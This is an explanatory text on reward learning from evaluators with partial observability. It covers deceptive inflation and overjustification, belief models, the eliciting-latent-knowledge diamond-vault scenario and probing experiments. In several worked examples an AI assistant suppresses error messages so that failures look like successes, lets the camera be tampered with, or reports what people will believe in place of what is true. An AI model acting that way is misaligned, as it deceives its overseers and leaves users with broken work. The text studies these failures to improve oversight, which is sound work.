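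## Learning from a human evaluator who sees less than the system

Developers train many AI systems on human feedback. People rate or compare what a system has done, and a program called a reward model learns to predict their judgments. The developers then adjust the system so that the reward model scores its behaviour as highly as possible.

A rating reflects what the evaluator believes happened, which may differ from what happened. The printer's owner who types "ok, thanks" may also click thumbs-up, even though the printer will drop off the network again that evening. Training on such clicks rewards advice that sounds clear, whether or not it works. Interpreting ratings correctly requires a human belief model, which describes what an evaluator concludes about events from what they could observe.

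### Rating what one can see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what goes wrong without such a model. They point out that ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it consulted. In their main examples, an assistant installs software on someone's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log of messages.

Let s be everything that happened, o the record the evaluator saw, and G(s) how much the evaluator would value s if they knew about it. B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to s after seeing o. The rating is then an average over everything that might have happened:

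rating of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Evaluators often compare two records instead of giving numbers. Lang and colleagues assume that these choices follow the noisy-choice model described for weaker game partners, so a bigger difference in ratings makes the choice more predictable. With enough comparisons, a program can work out the differences between the ratings. If evaluators see everything, these are also the differences in true value, and training leads to the best behaviour, but if they see only a record, it leads to the behaviour that produces the best-looking records.

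Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1. When the log contains an error message, the evaluator knows that the installation failed and rates it −1. When the log is clean, they think there is a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a failure they can't see, so they rate the installation 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

Suppose installations succeed 60 percent of the time, and the assistant can do one of three things. It can keep an ordinary log, which shows every error. It can suppress the error messages, so every log looks clean. Or it can add a long report that proves each success but wastes the user's time, which lowers the value of a success to 0.9.

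| Behaviour | True value | Average rating | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Suppressed errors | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Long report | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Suppressing errors gets by far the best ratings. It also removes any incentive to install the software properly, because a hidden failure earns the same 0.8 as a success. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the evaluator overestimates the results more than under the best behaviour and gives higher ratings. The definition doesn't require the system to intend to deceive anyone.

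If the assistant cannot suppress errors, the long report gets the best ratings, although users would be better off with the ordinary log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The evaluator underestimates the results less, but the true value goes down. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail and has no time left to plan the next steps.

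Lang and colleagues proved that, if the same events always produce the same record, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the top-rated behaviour isn't truly the best and the best behaviour isn't top-rated. For any behaviour, the average rating minus the true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the top-rated behaviour than for the best one, because the top-rated behaviour has a higher rating and a lower true value. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate must be smaller, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues also review experiments which found that feedback from evaluators with limited information or time can produce misleading behaviour.

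An evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly would give ratings that were right on average. If the assistant suppressed every error, this evaluator would estimate a 60 percent chance of success after a clean log and rate it 0.2, the true average. But training changes how the system behaves. A belief that was reasonable when logs showed most errors becomes badly wrong once the assistant suppresses them, and the evaluator cannot tell from the clean logs that this has happened.

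### One equation with two unknowns

A training program that isn't given the values of success and failure has to infer them from the evaluator's ratings. If it assumes the evaluator sees everything, it treats the rating of a clean log as the true value of the outcome that produced the log, so it values an unseen failure at 0.8, the same as a success.

A program with the correct belief model knows that the 0.8 is an average. If S is the value of a success and U the value of an unseen failure, the rating gives it one equation:

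0.9 × S + 0.1 × U = 0.8

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation:

| Value of success, S | Value of unseen failure, U | Rating of a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.8 |

More ratings of clean logs don't help, because the evaluator would give each one 0.8 whichever row was true. The true values are in the first row, but a program that inferred the last row would train the assistant to fail and hide it, which is worse than being indifferent between success and hidden failure. Lang and colleagues also give an example where values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than training with no belief model.

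The program needs another fact about the evaluator's values. If it assumes that seen and unseen failures are equally bad, the rating of logs with error messages shows that U is −1. The equation then gives the correct value, S = (0.8 + 0.1) / 0.9 = 1. The assumption is reasonable here because not seeing the error message doesn't make a user any better off when the software doesn't work.

Comparisons are also enough in this example. They reveal only the difference between the two ratings, 0.8 − (−1) = 1.8. Under the same assumption, a success is 1.8 / 0.9 = 2 better than a failure. The program needs only this difference, not the two separate values, to choose between behaviours.

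Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean the set of differences that feedback can't settle. They assume that the value of a whole task is the sum of the values of its steps, which rules out some candidates and sometimes leaves only the right one. In one of their examples, the assistant installs Python and then a package called NumPy, and the feedback is enough to identify the right candidate. In another, it installs a graphics driver and then a tool called CUDA. A successful installation of CUDA looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases, which is consistent with an absurdly high value for suppressing messages.

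Lang and colleagues tested both examples in simulation, with two settings each. Ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour in all four cases. In one, the simulated evaluator took silence to mean that NumPy had installed correctly, and the assistant learned to skip the installation. Training with the belief model chose the best behaviour in three of the four cases. It failed in one CUDA case, where the feedback left some ambiguity. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because there was ambiguity in that case too. Training with the belief model also used the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody would have for a real person.

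A slightly wrong belief model may still be good enough. Suppose the program thinks an evaluator who sees a clean log puts the chance of success at 85 percent, when the evaluator actually puts it at 90. The program would calculate S as (0.8 + 0.15) / 0.85, or about 1.12 instead of 1. Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the belief model generally lead to small errors in the inferred values, as long as the correct model would leave no ambiguity.

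Another remedy is to let evaluators investigate some of the cases fully, though this takes more effort. An evaluator who checks a few clean logs and finds a hidden failure will rate it −1, which gives the program the missing value directly. This works only if the evaluator can recognise the failure once they have all the evidence.

### Seeing everything and still missing the problem

An evaluator who can't see the error messages has a knowledge gap. A programmer who reads every line of some code and still misses a security hole has a capability gap, and fuller records won't help. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extended the theory to cover both. They also dropped the assumption that people assign a probability to every possible course of events, which is unrealistic for any complex task. In their version, an evaluator thinks in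 terms of features, such as whether code is valid, simple or insecure:

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature) × (value of feature)

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature)

In the first example, a child named Alice rates four stories, and the program knows which features she perceives in each. One story has non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson, and she rates it 1. Another has three times as much non-linear storytelling and twice as much moral lesson, and she rates it 4. The only values that fit both ratings are 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for a moral lesson. She gives −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral lesson, so rule-breaking is worth −2. She gives 0 to a scary story with a moral lesson, so scariness is worth 1. These four ratings are enough to predict how much she would like any other mixture of these features.

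Alice's beliefs about the stories are correct, but the method can also work when an evaluator's beliefs are wrong. Suppose a programmer values valid code at 2 and a security hole at −5. They miss the hole in one valid piece of code and rate it 2. If they miss every hole, the value of a hole never affects a rating, and the program could infer that holes are good. But if they notice the hole in another valid piece and rate it −3, the program can infer that a hole is worth −5. It can then correct the first rating from 2 to −3, although the programmer still thinks that code is fine.

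The evaluator therefore doesn't have to understand everything, but they must sometimes notice every kind of problem that matters. More generally, Lang and Forré say the ambiguity disappears if one can reconstruct the actual features of every possible outcome by adding and subtracting the evaluator's beliefs about the records they have seen. They call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity.

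Thinking in features also explains why the software example needed an extra assumption. If the evaluator cares about the feature "failed" but not about whether the failure was visible, seen and unseen failures automatically have the same value.

To make the correction, the program must establish that the first piece of code contains a hole and that the programmer missed it. Both are hard to establish, and better detection helps only with the first. If the program wrongly assumed that the programmer had seen the hole, it would treat the rating of 2 as evidence that holes do no harm.

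### When an imperfect belief model is enough

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about or a record of what they believe about each. Lang and Forré asked when a different model could stand in for the evaluator's real one. In their terms, one belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the other can. They proved that if a model covers the real one and is complete, any feature values that reproduce the ratings will lead to the true values. Covering alone isn't enough, because the substitute may leave more ambiguity than the real model.

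Suppose an evaluator thinks only about whether an installation failed, while the substitute model distinguishes a network failure from a full disk. The program can translate the substitute's categories into the evaluator's by adding the two kinds of failure together. The same translation has to work for beliefs. If the evaluator sees a clean log and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the installation failed, the substitute's probabilities for the two kinds of failure must also add up to 10 percent. The substitute can use finer categories than the evaluator, but it must not correct for anything the evaluator overlooks.

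Lang and Forré considered a robot hand that moves around a grid of four squares and should press a button. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so they can't tell which row the hand is in. They also don't care which way round the scene is. A model that tracks the exact position of the hand and button can replace the evaluator's simpler one, as long as it gives mirror-image situations the same value. Without that restriction, the model could add 1 to the value of pressing in one position and subtract 1 in its mirror image. The evaluator considers the two equally likely whenever they see either, so the changes cancel out in every rating and the feedback can't reveal the mistake.

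### Borrowing beliefs from a language model

For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the activations of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as a language model. Researchers have found many human concepts in such activations by calculating weighted sums, in the same way as the probes for a user's education do. This gives some reason to hope that a simple translation to an evaluator's features exists, and the method never has to find it. The procedure has three steps:

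1. One version of the model reads what the evaluator saw. The researchers adapt this version so that its activations reflect only what the evaluator would notice.
2. A program finds weights for these activations so that their weighted sum matches the evaluator's ratings.
3. A second, unadapted version reads a full account of what happened. The program applies the same weights to its activations to calculate the true value, which the developers then use for training.

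In the code example, the adapted version would register the security hole the programmer noticed but not the one they missed. The program would learn a negative weight for security holes from the low rating. The unadapted version would register both holes, so the same weight would also lower the value of the code the programmer had approved.

Lang and Forré call adapting the first version the most speculative part, and they suggest several approaches. If the evaluator only lacks information, it may be enough to show the model just what the evaluator saw, which resembles the character view that stopped role-playing models from leaking secrets. If the evaluator also understands less than the model, they suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version.

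None of these is sure to reproduce a person's blind spots. In the exam experiments, a short instruction to play a weak student barely changed models' answers. Even when an instruction changes what a model writes, it may not change the model's activations. Lang and Forré cite evidence that activations can reveal whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. They also cite a more encouraging study, in which the activations of a model trained to predict people's behaviour helped predict human brain activity in the same task. An earlier version of a model may be less capable overall but still notice things that people miss, and vice versa.

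If the adaptation fails, the belief model is itself subject to the curse of knowledge. The adapted version would register a hole that the programmer missed, the program would pair that hole with a high rating, and the resulting weight would imply that holes are harmless.

Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary and report no experiment on it. Nobody has shown that a foundation model can match a real evaluator's beliefs closely enough, or that the corrected values would lead to better behaviour. The guarantee requires an exact match and assumes that people's values are a weighted sum of features. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate matches to future work. When evaluators only compare outcomes, the inferred values may not be correct even in theory, because the total strength of a model's activations varies across inputs.

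The method also requires a very capable model. To correct a rating of a mathematical proof, for instance, the unadapted version must be able to determine whether the proof is right when the evaluator can't. If the model already has the information the evaluator lacks, why not have it share that information with the evaluator?

### Asking the system what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to explain why this may not work. An AI system operates the many locks and devices of a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans protect the diamond. Others let a thief take it but leave a fake in its place or tamper with the camera, so the video looks just as good.

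To predict the video correctly in such a case, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because it affects the system's predictions but doesn't appear in what people see. They imagine adding a component, the reporter, that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

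People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They might use simple plans and obvious break-ins, and hope that it will also answer correctly when they can't tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce:

- The direct translator finds the part of the system's calculations that represents where the diamond is, and puts that into words.
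- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions and people answer all of them correctly. Both reporters then score 1,000, so the training data give no reason to prefer either. If people get ten answers wrong, the human simulator still scores 1,000, because it reproduces their mistakes, while the direct translator scores 990. When the video later shows a diamond that is no longer there, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

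The human simulator may have a perfect model of its partner, but it fails because it uses that model to predict what the person will believe and gives the prediction as its answer. The training program in the software example used a belief model to correct for the evaluator's mistakes, whereas the human simulator uses one to reproduce them. An accurate partner model therefore doesn't ensure honest answers, and it can help a reporter succeed in training without being honest.

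### Trying to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would always produce the direct translator. They treated the search as a game in which one player proposes a method and the other can reject it by describing a single plausible situation where it fails.

The first proposals improve the training data. One person could secretly tamper with the camera, fool a second person who watches the video, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitated the second person would get these questions wrong. But a different bad reporter would get them right by imitating a more careful human who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

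People could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world and then label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues argue that, even if the assistants are honest, a system could learn some things with less computation than anyone would need to explain them. For example, training a program to predict how a protein folds may take much less computation than training one to explain why it folds that way. People using a similar amount of computing power would then be unable to learn some of what the system knows.

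Other proposals keep the same data and penalise some property that the human simulator is likely to have. The table summarises four of them.

| What the training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translating a very large system's calculations may be more complex still |
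| Computing time | The direct translator can reuse work the system has already done | Imitating a person may take less time than searching a very large system |
| Reliance on late stages of the calculation | The human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last | The system may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true |
| Inconsistent answers to related questions | The human simulator treats each case separately | A reporter could work out which answers will look consistent to people |

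Suppose a thief tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then waits to see whether the diamond is safe to steal. Once the thief controls the camera, the system can work out that people will believe the diamond is there, although the theft may or may not happen. A reporter under pressure to use only early calculations could stop at that point and report that the diamond is safe.

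These objections are not equally strong. Christiano and colleagues thought their objection to penalising computing time left more hope than the earlier ones, because cleverly chosen training questions might make honest translation the fastest way to succeed. They also considered their argument against consistency checks far from conclusive.

### Replies and later work

Christiano and colleagues consider the worst case mainly because a method that works only while AI systems can't outwit people may stop working soon after they can, with little warning. The systems they imagine reason with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. Real neural networks are much messier, so a method that fails in the imagined case could still work in practice. But they argue that some systems might reason this way at least some of the time, and that messiness probably won't make honest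 reporting easier.

Christiano and colleagues describe two more optimistic views. The first is that the problem will turn out to be easy, and that systems trained on questions people can answer will also answer harder ones honestly. This is plausible, since the system must already represent what happened, and putting that into words may be the simplest thing for the reporter to learn. But language models are also trained extensively to predict what people would write. Christiano and colleagues warn that as such models improve, it may become harder to tell whether they are expressing their own beliefs or predicting a person's.

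On the second view, people can avoid the problem for a while by using weaker systems and breaking tasks into parts small enough to check. Those systems could then help find a lasting solution. This depends on whether people can really understand the parts. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at about 50 percent.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since made the problem mathematically precise. It distinguishes two ways a system can know more than its evaluators. In a knowledge gap, the system observes something they can't, as the astronomer Johann Galle did when he pointed a telescope at Neptune. In a capability gap, both receive the same data but only the system can interpret it, as when a drone's laser measurements mean nothing to the person watching them. In both cases, the evaluators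 can't base their feedback directly on the fact in question.

Friedl and colleagues proved that no feedback-based training method that depends only on a system's behaviour can guarantee that the system will be honest, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Such a method may instead produce a system that simulates the evaluation.

A variation on their example of a system that answers questions about the weather shows the difficulty. Suppose evaluators check its answers against a weather station's readings. While the instruments work, an honest system and one that predicts the evaluators' verdicts give the same answers. If the wind gauge later jams at zero, the honest system may infer from the other readings that it is windy, while the one predicting verdicts reports no wind.

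The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely. It also doesn't exclude methods that examine systems' internal workings to choose between those that behave equally well. Christiano and colleagues attempted this with penalties on complexity and computing time.

Some evidence suggests that a model's activations can reveal what it knows when its answers don't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes, especially on the models' middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

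The researchers had created the errors and knew the right answers, so they could check the probes' results against them. For questions that nobody can answer, they would have to train a probe on easier questions and hope it still worked. A probe trained this way is a simple kind of reporter, and it could also learn to track what a person would conclude.
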